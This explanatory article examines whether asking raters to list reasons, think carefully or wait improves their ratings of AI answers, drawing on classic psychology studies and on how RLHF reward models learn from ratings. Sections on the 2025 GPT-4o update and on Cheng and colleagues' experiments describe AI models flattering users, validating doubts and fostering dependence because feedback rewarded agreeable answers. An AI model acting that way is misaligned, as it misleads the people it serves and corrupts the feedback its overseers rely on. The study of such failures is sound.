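# Does asking people to reflect improve or degrade their evaluations of AI answers?

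## What a reflection prompt is, and what makes a rating better or worse

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude ask people to rate the assistants' answers. The companies use these ratings to compare versions of a model and to train later versions to give answers that people rate highly. Many ratings take a second or two, as when a user presses a thumbs-up button after reading an answer.

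A reflection prompt is any instruction to list reasons, think carefully or wait before giving a rating. A momentary rating is one a person gives without such an instruction, during or right after reading an AI answer, and a considered judgment is one given after reflection. The word "considered" describes only how the person arrived at the rating. Whether the rating is any better is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on the prompt and on what "better" means.

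### How people rate AI answers

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the easiest to collect but among the hardest to interpret. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, warns that the users who give them may not be typical, and that people tend to flag very good or very bad conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations from Anthropic's thumbs feedback. It points out that each rating applies to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked or how the same user would have rated a different reply.

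Raters using a scale pick a number. Participants in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) scored the quality of each answer from one to five. Those in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) answered seven scale questions about an AI response and commented in their own words. Scales give more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, call a single number "a poor proxy for the quality of natural language" and note that raters who use whole-number scales often produce ties.

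In a pairwise preference, the rater chooses the better of two AI answers to the same request instead of giving a number. On *compar:IA* (2026), a French government website that collects such choices, users type any request and read two answers side by side. They can react to single messages or vote on the whole conversation, and they learn which models wrote the answers only afterwards.

Surveys cover a longer stretch of use. Programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sometimes see the question "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the replies are a simple measure of satisfaction, separate from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company cannot use them to train its models. Other surveys are sent days later, when users have had time to find out whether the answer was useful.

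### From ratings to training

Ratings feed fairly directly into evaluation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives each promising new version of a model to a small number of users before launch, then looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and their patterns of use. This is an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while the rest keep the old one.

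Ratings enter training by a longer route, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. An early, well-documented example is Sparrow, a chatbot that Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind and described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Their raters read an unfinished conversation, saw several possible replies and picked the best. The team then trained a second model, called a reward model, to give every reply a score that would reproduce the raters' choices. If two replies have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). For scores of 2 and 1, that chance is about 73%.

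Sparrow then wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. The team penalized Sparrow for straying too far from the original model, because otherwise it can learn to give only a single reply that happens to score well. They also trained a separate model to detect broken rules, such as a rule against threatening statements. Then they collected new ratings of the improved chatbot and repeated the cycle.

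A reward model of this kind learns what raters chose, whatever their reasons. If raters give a warm tone more weight than a correct date, the reward model learns to do the same, and so does the assistant trained with it. A reflection prompt could therefore change how the assistant behaves if it shifts these attribute weights (how much each feature of an answer counts towards the overall judgment) even slightly in the same direction for most raters. Developers now combine human ratings with other training material, including examples that models generate from written specifications, but Sharma and colleagues judge that human feedback still plays a central role. They add that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

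### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began fully reversing the update on Monday.

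OpenAI traced part of the problem to its use of ratings. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and now planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

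OpenAI had also relied too heavily on quick ratings when testing the model. A/B tests suggested that users liked it, and automated evaluations looked good, but some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong.

The GPT-4o episode is weak evidence for reflection prompts in particular, though it understandably made people want more considered ratings. Several changes acted together, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the fault. The testers who sensed it had spent a long time with the model and knew the company's standards well. They reported a feeling and had not been told to list reasons, so critics of prompts that ask for reasons could cite the case about as readily as supporters could.

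People seem to rate some answers highly even when those answers serve them badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, in which people read answers from or chatted with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI model about a conflict between people. Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use that model again. In the experiment where people discussed a real conflict of their own, the sycophantic model also left them 25% surer that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The experiments did not test whether a reflection prompt would make people's ratings better match how well an answer served them.

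### Three prompts under one name

Instructions to list reasons, to think carefully and to wait are all reflection prompts, but they set different tasks, so evidence about one isn't necessarily evidence about the others. Each also changes more than how much people reflect.

A reasons prompt asks the rater to write why they like or dislike something before rating it. It might read, "Before you rate this answer, write down what you like and dislike about it." Putting a reaction into words takes time and usually means looking at the answer again. The rater also knows that someone may read the rationale, the written reason for the rating, and may lean towards reasons that are easy to defend. Good experiments try to hold some of this constant. In a well-known study of posters, which Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) summarises, the comparison group also gave reasons,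 but for their choice of degree subject. A comment box after the rating scale differs from a reasons prompt because the rater has already settled on a number, unless they knew the box was coming.

The wording of a reasons prompt also matters. In *Thinking too much*, their work on jams and college courses, Wilson and Schooler (1991) treated "analyse your reasons" and "evaluate all the attributes" as separate instructions. People who analyse their reasons have to find the relevant features themselves, and may stop at the two or three that come to mind. A fixed list of attributes prevents that, but it also replaces the rater's idea of what matters with the researcher's. Glaese and colleagues did something similar with AI answers. Before choosing the best reply, their raters had to judge whether each one was plausible and, if it came with evidence from the internet, whether that evidence supported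 it. Stranges and Yang restrict the rater further, to writing down only what an answer is missing, which leaves no occasion to mention what it did well. Software then turns the text into a score by measuring how close it is in meaning to the answer.

An instruction to think carefully might read, "Take your time, and read the answer closely before you rate it." This calls for time and attention, but raters don't have to put their thoughts into words. They may also infer from the instruction that there is a mistake to find. Some studies set only a minimum time, which is weaker. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, participants had to ask the AI at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on the task. Such a rule ensures that participants are exposed to the answers, but they can still spend the time thinking about something else.

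A prompt that relies on waiting could say, "You received this answer two days ago. How would you rate it now?" People use the answer in the meantime and learn things, so more has changed than the time. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that requested a rating right after a conversation with an AI model, and another when a related email suggested that the person might have acted on the answer. The second rating came 44 hours later on average. By then some participants had run the code or checked the answer against another source. One had confidently passed on an AI model's description of a workplace policy, then heard from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. The follow-up screen also displayed the original conversation, which helped people remember it. A lower second rating may therefore owe little to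 the wait itself, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight.

### Five yardsticks

Evidence that a prompt changes ratings does not show that it makes them worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), who ran the poster study, suspected that listing reasons does harm, but they conceded that the new attitudes might be better informed and less impulsive than the old ones. Judging whether a rating is better or worse requires a standard, and at least five are in use.

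| Yardstick | A rating is better when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | it matches a known answer, for example by marking down a false claim | many requests, such as those for personal advice, have no answer key |
| Expert agreement | it is close to the rating of people who know the subject | experts and users may want different things |
| Stability | the same person gives the same rating when asked again | people can repeat a mistake |
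| Later satisfaction | it matches how pleased the person is after living with the result | people can be happy with a false belief |
| Later behaviour | it predicts what the person goes on to do, such as using the answer or coming back for more | people return to things that serve them badly |

Much of the practice of judging whether a rating is better or worse comes from research on subjects other than AI. Wilson and Schooler compared students' ratings of jams with experts' ratings, and the poster study measured how satisfied students were later with the poster they took home. Other work compares attitudes with behaviour. A lesson from the science-education publisher JoVE describes findings that thinking about the reasons for an attitude can weaken the link between that attitude and what people do.

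A rating of an AI answer can look good by one yardstick and bad by another. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, high quality ratings went together with a stated intention to return, so the ratings look sound by the yardstick of later behaviour, provided people do as they say. But in the experiment with written scenarios, the flattering answers took the user's side in disputes where most human readers had judged the user to be in the wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that thumbs-up rates fell below average in conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values, often with expressions of regret, but stayed above average when the user had apparently adopted a false belief. People who never discover an error have no reason to regret it, so they can stay satisfied with an inaccurate answer.

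The same prompt can make a rating better by one standard and worse by another. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for an eight-week plan to prepare for a ten-kilometre run. The answer is friendly and clearly laid out, but the distances increase too steeply in week six. The user's momentary rating is 6 on a seven-point scale. After a reasons prompt, the user writes that the tone is gushing and that week six looks hard, and gives a 4. A running coach gives a 3. The prompt has improved the rating if the standard is agreement with experts.

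Now suppose that the user follows the plan, takes week six gently, finishes the race happy and immediately asks the assistant for another plan. The original 6 then predicted later satisfaction and behaviour better than the 4 did. If the user also gives a 6 when asked again a month later without the prompt, the 4 was unstable too. Even its agreement with the coach may be a coincidence, because the user might have taken off both points for the gushing tone and none for the faulty schedule.

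There are three competing views of how reflection prompts produce results like these. The first is that reflection, especially listing reasons, makes ratings worse because people give more weight to the attributes that are easiest to put into words. The second is that reflection improves ratings because people notice errors and omissions that they miss on a quick reading. The third is that people often have no settled opinion, and the prompt helps create one. An opinion formed while answering a question is called a constructed preference, and it depends on how the question is worded.

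## The view that listing reasons makes judgments worse

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler made the best-known case that listing reasons makes judgments worse in the early 1990s, with experiments on jams, college courses and posters. Loran Nordgren and Ap Dijksterhuis later added experiments on whether people give the same rating twice. None of this work involved AI answers, so applying it to AI ratings is an extrapolation.

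The argument begins with the idea that people often know how they feel about something without knowing why. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues describe someone who looks at a Monet and likes it. When this person tries to explain the feeling, the thoughts that come most easily are that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a boring subject. These sound like sensible reasons, so the person decides they don't much like the painting after all.

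Wilson and colleagues accept that people often find reasons that suit the feeling they already have. Their claim is about cases where the reasons that come to mind most easily point away from that feeling, and they think such cases are common enough to matter. Schooler had found something similar with memory, where people who described a face in words remembered it less well afterwards.

### How the weights shift

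When asked to list reasons, raters first think of features that are easy to put into words. After writing these down, they give them more weight than before, and their ratings move towards whatever those features imply. Over the following days, they gradually forget the reasons and return to their usual way of judging.

Wilson and colleagues describe this as a change in attribute weights. A weighted sum makes the idea easier to follow:

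V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

V is the overall value a person puts on something. Each s is the score of one attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, and the weights add up to 1. The formula only describes how the person's overall judgment depends on the parts. People don't do this sum in their heads and may not know their weights.

In an invented example, a user asks an AI assistant how to request shorter working hours from a manager who is also a friend. Answer A deals with the awkwardness of the friendship but is one long paragraph. Answer B would suit almost any employee and has headings, bullet points and a sample email. On a ten-point scale, A scores 8 for fit to the user's situation and 4 for visible structure, while B scores 5 for fit and 9 for structure.

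Suppose that the rater, when not asked to list reasons, gives fit a weight of .7 and structure a weight of .3. Then A is worth .7 × 8 + .3 × 4 = 6.8 and B is worth .7 × 5 + .3 × 9 = 6.2, so the rater prefers A.

Now suppose the same rater is asked to list reasons. "Clear headings" and "easy to scan" are quick to write, but explaining why A feels meant for this particular user takes more effort, so the rater writes mostly about layout. If the weights move to .4 for fit and .6 for structure, A falls to 5.6, B rises to 7.4 and the rater chooses B. The rater's scores for each feature haven't changed, but the rater prefers B whenever the weight on fit is below .625.

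A week later, the rater may well prefer A again as the effect of listing reasons fades. But the company still has the recorded vote for B, and a reward model trained on many such votes would learn to favour headings.

Research on how people judge image quality offers some support for the shift in weights. According to *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!* (2022), earlier experiments suggested that people who explain their choices pay more attention to the less important attributes, while people who decide silently put more emphasis on the most important one. In the example above, explaining would shift weight from fit to structure.

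The formula doesn't show which weights are right. To conclude that a shift in weights makes a rating worse, Wilson and colleagues openly assume that people left to themselves usually weigh things in a way that suits them, even if they couldn't describe it. They quote the old saying "I may not know why, but I know what I like." If a rater's usual weights are poor, the same shift could improve the rating. A reasons prompt might also change the scores, for instance if the rater rereads answer A and notices a mistake in it. People who think reflection helps mostly expect it to do so by changing the scores.

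### Jams

In the most famous of the experiments, Wilson and Schooler had 49 college students taste five brands of strawberry jam and compared the students' preferences with the ratings of trained tasters. The brands covered nearly the whole range of quality. According to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's JoVE lesson on the study, the trained tasters had ranked them 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and somewhere in the mid-forties.

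After the tasting, about half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The rest, the control group, wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. The experimenter said the exercise was just to organize their thoughts, and threw the sheets away. Everyone then rated the jams on a nine-point scale. According to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, a second experimenter collected these ratings without knowing which group each student was in, and the students put their forms into a covered box.

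The study measured quality by the correlation between each student's ranking of the jams and the experts' ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which is generally sceptical of the idea that people decide better without thinking, reports an average correlation of .55 for the students who had written about their degree and .11 for those who had written about the jams.

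With five jams, a student who ranked them as the experts did, but swapped the best with the third-best, would have a rank correlation of .60 with the experts. Swapping the best with the fourth-best instead would lower it to .10. The typical student in the control group was therefore roughly right about which jams were good. Among the students who gave reasons, agreement with the experts was so low that it could have been zero.

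Students who analysed their reasons spread their ratings over about as wide a range as the others did. They still had definite likes and dislikes, but for different jams. The ratings therefore don't fit the explanation that writing reasons simply muddled the students, who then gave every jam a middling score. The model predicts ratings like these if students who have just written about tartness or lumps start to judge jam mainly by those qualities.

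### Courses

Taste is unusually hard to put into words, and little depends on how someone rates a jam. Wilson and Schooler's second study examined a more practical choice, based on written information. They gave 243 students detailed descriptions of nine psychology courses they could take, and looked at how the students rated the courses and which ones they registered for. The "experts" this time were students who had already taken and evaluated the courses.

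The study split students into three groups. The control group only read the course descriptions. The second group also wrote down why they might or might not want to take each course. The third group paused at each detail to mark whether it drew them towards the course or put them off. Wilson and Schooler found that the choices of the second and third groups matched expert opinion less well than those of the control group.

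The two instructions seem to have worsened students' judgments in different ways. Writing reasons drew their attention to poor criteria, much as it had with jam. Rating every piece of information made them discriminate less between the courses. Students who have just considered each fact separately tend to weigh the facts more equally than they should, and because most courses have both good and bad points, the courses then look more alike.

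The weighted sum shows why that matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a student cares mostly about teaching. One course scores 9 for teaching, 6 for topic, 4 for timetable and 5 for assessment. Another scores 4, 5, 7 and 6 in the same categories. With a weight of .7 on teaching and .1 on each of the others, the totals are 7.8 and 4.6, so the choice is easy. With four equal weights, they are 6.0 and 5.5. The student still prefers the first course, but by a small enough margin that a whim could change the choice.

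Writing reasons had a weaker effect than the jam study might lead one to expect. Wilson and Schooler found no significant difference in ratings between students who wrote reasons and a control group who only read. At registration, however, students who wrote reasons and students who rated every piece of information were both less likely than the control group to sign up for the highly rated courses, though no more likely to sign up for the poorly rated ones. Rating every piece of information did more harm than writing reasons.

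That last result suggests that giving raters a checklist may not fix the problems with asking them for reasons, since working through all the features one by one led to the worst choices. It is uncertain whether the same would happen with AI answers. Course descriptions and long AI answers both contain many facts of unequal importance, but one false statement in an answer can matter more than everything else in it, and a checklist might help a rater find it.

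### Posters

Both studies measured the quality of people's judgments by their agreement with experts, a weakness their own researchers pointed out. A student who prefers a different jam from the experts hasn't made a mistake. The studies can show that listing reasons moves people away from expert taste, but not that it leaves them worse off.

The poster study was meant to answer this objection. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia each looked at five posters. Two showed paintings, a Monet and a Van Gogh. The other three were humorous: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". In an earlier test with other people, the paintings had been far more popular.

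Students in the reasons group had half a page per poster to describe why they liked or disliked it. The control group wrote about their degree, their choice of university and their career plans. As in the jam study, the experimenter threw the reasons away before the students gave their ratings. She then told the students that the experiment was over and that each of them could take home a copy of any poster as a small extra. She left the room while they chose. The posters were rolled up with only the blank side showing, so she couldn't see which one a student had taken when she returned.

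| Poster | Liking, control group | Liking, reasons group | Took it home, control group | Took it home, reasons group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Students rated how much they liked each poster on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who listed reasons liked both paintings less than the control group did and all three humorous posters more. In the control group, 20 of 21 students took home a painting, compared with 14 of 22 in the reasons group.

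The written reasons give some idea of how this happened. Students wrote nearly three per poster. About a fifth of the reasons concerned colour, just over half concerned other things in the picture, and 22% mentioned feelings or memories. On average, students wrote 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting. They seem to have found it easier to say what was nice about a funny picture of a cat than about a painting of water lilies.

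Research assistants then judged what attitude each set of reasons implied. This implied attitude had an average correlation of .93 with the student's later ratings, and a correlation of .58 with the choice of poster. The .93 correlation alone doesn't show that the reasons changed anyone's mind, because people who already love a poster will also write nice things about it. The evidence for a change is that the two groups gave different ratings, even though they were divided at random and so should have had similar tastes to begin with.

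### Three weeks later

At the end of the semester, a different experimenter phoned the students and reached 40 of the 43. Most had waited an average of 25 days, though the first few had waited about six months. She asked whether they still had the poster (and had them read out the manufacturer's name from the bottom edge), whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it and how much they would sell it for.

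Wilson and colleagues converted the answers to standard scores, on which 0 is the average for everyone in the study and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The control group averaged +.26 and the reasons group averaged −.26, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The gap was similar for what students said about the poster and what they had done with it.

The poster experiment answers the objection about expert taste better than another comparison with experts could. The students chose posters for themselves and were the only judges of the result, so the finding doesn't depend on anyone else's view of which posters were better. Students who had listed reasons later judged their own choices less favorably than those who hadn't.

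Research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, gives reason to expect the opposite result, because it has found that people usually grow fonder of an option once they have chosen it. This effect would have applied to both groups, but the reasons group still ended up less happy.

Wilson and colleagues found that the prompt had not simply made students like the posters less from the start. Before taking a poster home, students in the reasons group rated the one they later chose slightly higher than students in the control group rated theirs. The difference in later satisfaction remained after the researchers adjusted for those first ratings. The prompt also did not make students rate the posters more alike, since the gap between a student's highest and lowest rating was about the same in both groups.

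The remaining explanation is the model's, that writing about the cat poster's charm led students to give charm a lot of weight for an hour or so, and they took that poster home. Once they were living with it and no longer analysing their reasons, their usual weights came back, and most people with those weights prefer the Monet. This would also explain why analysing reasons can weaken the link between attitudes and later behaviour. In the poster study, where students chose within minutes of rating, ratings and choices matched equally well in both groups.

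There is too little data to confirm the fading directly. The least satisfied students were those who had listed reasons and taken a humorous poster, as the model predicts, but only six of them answered the phone. Students who had listed reasons and taken a painting were also less satisfied than control students who had taken one (−.10 against +.23). The model doesn't obviously explain that, unless the prompt had moved some of them from one painting to the other. Because the students' own choices determined these subgroups, Wilson and colleagues treat the breakdown as suggestive and base their conclusion on the comparison between the whole groups.

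Later satisfaction is also a better test of judgments about some objects than others. People live with a poster much as they first saw it, by glancing at it and feeling pleased or not, so it makes sense that a quick reaction would predict their later satisfaction. An AI answer can be similar, for example when someone asks for a bedtime story. When someone asks for code, though, their later satisfaction depends largely on whether the code runs. If listing reasons made them notice a missing step, their rating could end up closer to how they feel three weeks later.

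### Giving the same rating twice

The jam and poster studies suggest that listing reasons leads people to give features the wrong weights. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, investigate whether careful thought also makes those weights less consistent, so that people judge the same thing differently at different times. They illustrate the difference with someone who rates apartments entirely by the number of electrical sockets in the kitchen. This person has odd priorities but will reach the same verdict every time.

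In a 1996 experiment by Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone, people rated many faces that differed in six features. Those who thought about their reasons weighted the features less consistently from one face to the next. For example, they might count a hooked nose in one face's favour but against a later one. This suggests that listing reasons might make judgments less reliable, but the study did not examine whether people changed their rating of the same face.

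Nordgren and Dijksterhuis ran five experiments with the same design. Students rated a set of items, then rated them again 40 to 50 minutes later, mixed in with new items that made the first answers harder to remember. They marked each rating on a line with no numbers, and the researchers converted the marks to a 50-point range. The researchers measured inconsistency as the average distance between a student's two ratings of the same item, so a higher number means less consistent ratings.

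In the first experiment, on Chinese characters, one group heard that research had shown deliberate decisions to be more accurate, and had to think very hard about each character and look for clear reasons why it was attractive or unattractive. Another group heard that research favoured gut feeling, and had to go by their first impression. The next three experiments adapted these instructions. Although people were told to look for reasons, nobody had to write anything, so this was an instruction to think carefully and not a full reasons prompt.

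| What students rated | Number of students | Inconsistency, careful thought | Inconsistency, first impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Jellybeans | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 |
| Apartments with nine listed features | 90 (same students as below) | 6.60 | 5.18 |
| Apartments with three listed features | 90 (same students as above) | 4.54 | 4.91 |

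The jellybean experiment is the most useful one for judging reflection prompts because it had a third group. With only a "think hard" group and a "trust your gut" group, a difference could mean that gut feeling is especially reliable, not that careful thought does harm. So Nordgren and Dijksterhuis had some students simply taste the jellybeans and rate them, which is the equivalent of a momentary rating. These students' inconsistency was 3.44, close to the 3.19 of the first-impression group and below the 4.72 of the students who thought carefully. The instruction to think made people less consistent than they would have been if left alone, though only by about 1.3 points on a 50-point range.

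The painting experiment also tested whether careful thought made people more accurate. Half the paintings came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. Students overall rated the Museum of Modern Art paintings higher, but those who thought carefully were no better at telling the two groups apart than those who went by first impressions. On this evidence, careful thought made their judgments somewhat less stable without making them more accurate.

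"Careful thought" in these experiments was brief. In the first session, students who received the instruction spent an average of 4.6 seconds on each character and 3.9 seconds on each painting, compared with 2.4 and 2.3 seconds for the first-impression group. They spent 8.2 seconds on the jellybeans, compared with 5.7. About two extra seconds may be enough to disturb a first impression but not to replace it with a more considered judgment. A rater who spends five minutes on an AI answer and writes a paragraph about it is doing something quite different, and these experiments can't show whether that rater's judgments would be more or less stable.

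The inconsistency also differs from the fading in the poster study, where people analysed their reasons once and then went back to their usual way of judging. Here, the careful thinkers had similar instructions on both occasions and still moved further from their first ratings. If the weights explain this, they must have found somewhat different features each time they looked for reasons.

The apartments provide a test of that explanation. Careful thought did no measurable harm when there were only three features (location, price and size), which leave little room for the weights to vary, but it did harm when there were six more, such as carpet, a terrace or a nearby train station. The students saw each feature for two seconds, in random order, and could not go back to the list, so the careful thinkers were also working from memory. The evidence that the number of features made the difference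 is statistically borderline (p = .06).

In the fifth experiment, all 93 students thought carefully about Chinese characters, but under different instructions. Students who considered only symmetry had an inconsistency of 5.61, compared with 6.83 for those given the original instruction and 7.25 for those told to consider five attributes, including symmetry, complexity and balance. All three groups took about the same time. This fits the idea that having many things to weigh, rather than thinking itself, makes judgments less consistent. However, the experiment had no first-impression group, so it doesn't show that careful thought made even the five-attribute students less consistent.

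Nordgren and Dijksterhuis interpret their results much as Wilson and Schooler would. They compare deliberation to a spotlight, which lights up one part and leaves the rest in the dark. This suggests that asking people to reflect on an AI answer should do little harm when only one thing matters, such as whether a date is correct, and more harm when they have to balance tone, length, relevance and tact, as with advice about a quarrel or a career.

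The two kinds of harm would also have different effects on training. If careful thought only makes raters less consistent, their errors will point in different directions and partly cancel out when a company combines thousands of ratings, though the company will need more ratings to learn the same thing. If asking for reasons leads most raters to favor the same easily described features, as it seems to have done with the posters, more ratings won't correct the error. They would train the reward model to score answers with those features, such as headings, more reliably above others.

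## The view that reflection makes judgments better

Supporters of reflection prompts think that quick ratings of AI answers contain errors that most raters share. They argue that a rater in a hurry goes by what is visible at a glance, such as length, headings and a confident tone. A good prompt makes the rater check whether the answer is true and useful.

The example of the two answers about shorter working hours also works in reverse. Answer A, which dealt with the user's friendship with the manager, scored 8 for fit and 4 for structure, while the tidier but generic answer B scored 5 and 9. Suppose a rater skims both and, without any prompt, gives structure a weight of .6 and fit .4. B wins by 7.4 to 5.6. The company then asks, "Does this answer deal with your own situation? Copy out the part that does." If the question moves the weights to .3 for structure and .7 for fit, A wins by 6.8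 to 6.2.

The question can also change the scores. Suppose the rater searches B for anything about the friendship, finds nothing, and lowers B's score for fit from 5 to 3. A now wins whenever the weight on fit is above .5, rather than above .625 as before.

This follows the same logic as the argument that listing reasons does harm, so the disagreement is about two factual questions: what unprompted raters rely on, and whether a given prompt directs them to something more important. Here the company chose the question, which helps only if the company was right that fit matters most to this user.

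### What people reward when nobody prompts them

Several studies of AI answers have found that ratings follow surface cues. In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared answers from AI models that can search the web. They preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported its claims (.27 against .29 in a statistical model of people's choices). Citations that contradicted its claims had no significant effect. Many users would have seen the difference if they had opened the links, so asking them to reflect might well correct this fault.

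Confident wording has a similar effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) studied AI answers generated with varying assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies.

The broadest evidence comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, in which Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 AI answers that 1,396 people rated in late 2023. Before rating any answers, these people stated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. The researchers calculated a rough measure of each quality from the answers' text. Among answers to the same request, ratings were at least as closely tied to length, formatting and refusal language as to these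 measures.

That comparison favours surface cues, because a computer can count words exactly but can only estimate factuality. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each AI model, people who prioritised a quality favoured answers from models with a good reputation for it. Raters therefore respond to more than length and layout. Length may also be a reasonable clue, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user needs.

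Citations don't always make raters prefer an answer. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. They also marked answers down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

A detailed rating form may not be enough to stop raters from relying on surface cues. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) scored AI answers on several separate criteria and explained their scores, but they still relied on length and the number of references, and reduced the criteria to a few general impressions. A prompt will probably help only if it makes raters do something they can't do from a general impression.

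### Asking raters to quote their evidence

The best evidence that a prompt can have this effect comes from ratings of web pages, not AI answers. For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge how relevant web pages were to a search. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis.

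In the standard task, workers read a description of what a searcher wanted, looked at a page and chose one of four ratings, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In the rationale task, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. In a two-stage task, other workers then reviewed the rating and the quotation. The researchers collected five ratings for each of 700 pages under each design, a total of 10,500, and compared them with existing ratings from TREC, a long-running programme for testing search engines.

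| Task | Accuracy, relevant or not | Accuracy, three levels of relevance | Agreement between workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, rating only | 65% | 47% | .61 |
| One worker, rating and quotation | 80% | 64% | .79 |
| One worker with a quotation, plus one reviewer | 85% | 75% | .85 |

Fleiss' kappa, the measure of agreement, is 0 when workers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The figures in the last column use only two categories, relevant and not relevant.

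Requiring a quotation was enough to raise the accuracy of workers' ratings from 65% to 80%, without anyone using the quotations' content. McDonnell and colleagues suggest two reasons. Finding a plausible quotation for a random rating takes about as much effort as doing the task honestly, whereas a worker who only has to click can do so without much thought. Workers also know that someone can easily check whether the quotation supports the rating.

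Collecting more ratings per page achieves part of this gain without any prompt. When the researchers combined five workers' ratings of each page, accuracy was 86% in the standard task and 92% in the rationale task, so the prompt improved accuracy by 6 percentage points instead of 15.

Workers who had done at least 20 of the tasks took only slightly longer when they gave a quotation, averaging 29 seconds instead of 27. These workers made up only 8% of the total but supplied about half the ratings. Newcomers took longer to get used to the rationale task, and a company that asks ordinary users for an occasional rating would mostly be dealing with newcomers. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues, which had annotators mark several phrases in each film review, rationales doubled the time.

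Quotations also help a second person find mistakes. One worker, judging a page for someone who wanted to adopt a dog, chose "definitely not relevant" but quoted a passage about dogs in need of a new home. The reviewer saw the contradiction and changed the rating to "definitely relevant". Overall, reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced none. One worker plus four reviewers reached 96% accuracy. The reviewers' high agreement is less impressive than it looks, though, because they had all seen the same first rating and quotation.

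Some of the improvement may not have come from reflection. Both tasks paid five cents, and workers were free to leave. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some may have avoided or abandoned the rationale task because they expected it to take longer. If careless workers were the most likely to leave, the remaining ratings would be more accurate even if the prompt changed nobody's judgment. In the part of the data they could still analyse, accuracy was higher with the prompt among both experienced workers (78.5%, compared with 63% without it) and inexperienced ones (74.7%, compared with 61.5%). A difference in experience therefore doesn't explain the gain, though a difference in how conscientious the workers were still might.

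### Why a quotation is different from a reason

Wilson and Schooler's students also had to justify their judgments of jam, and those judgments got worse. One explanation is that the two tasks require different kinds of information. To explain why they like a jam, people have to identify what caused a feeling, which they may not know. Workers who are asked which sentences make a page relevant can find them by reading the page, and anyone else can check their answers.

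Searching for a quotation also makes people reread the page, so it can correct the scores as well as the weights. A student trying to explain a taste, by contrast, may only think harder about whatever came to mind first.

The workers judging relevance also had a fairly clear standard, a written description of what the searcher wanted, while the students had only their own taste. The gain from quoting evidence may therefore depend on having a definite question to answer. It should carry over more easily to judging whether a medical claim is correct than to judging which poem is better.

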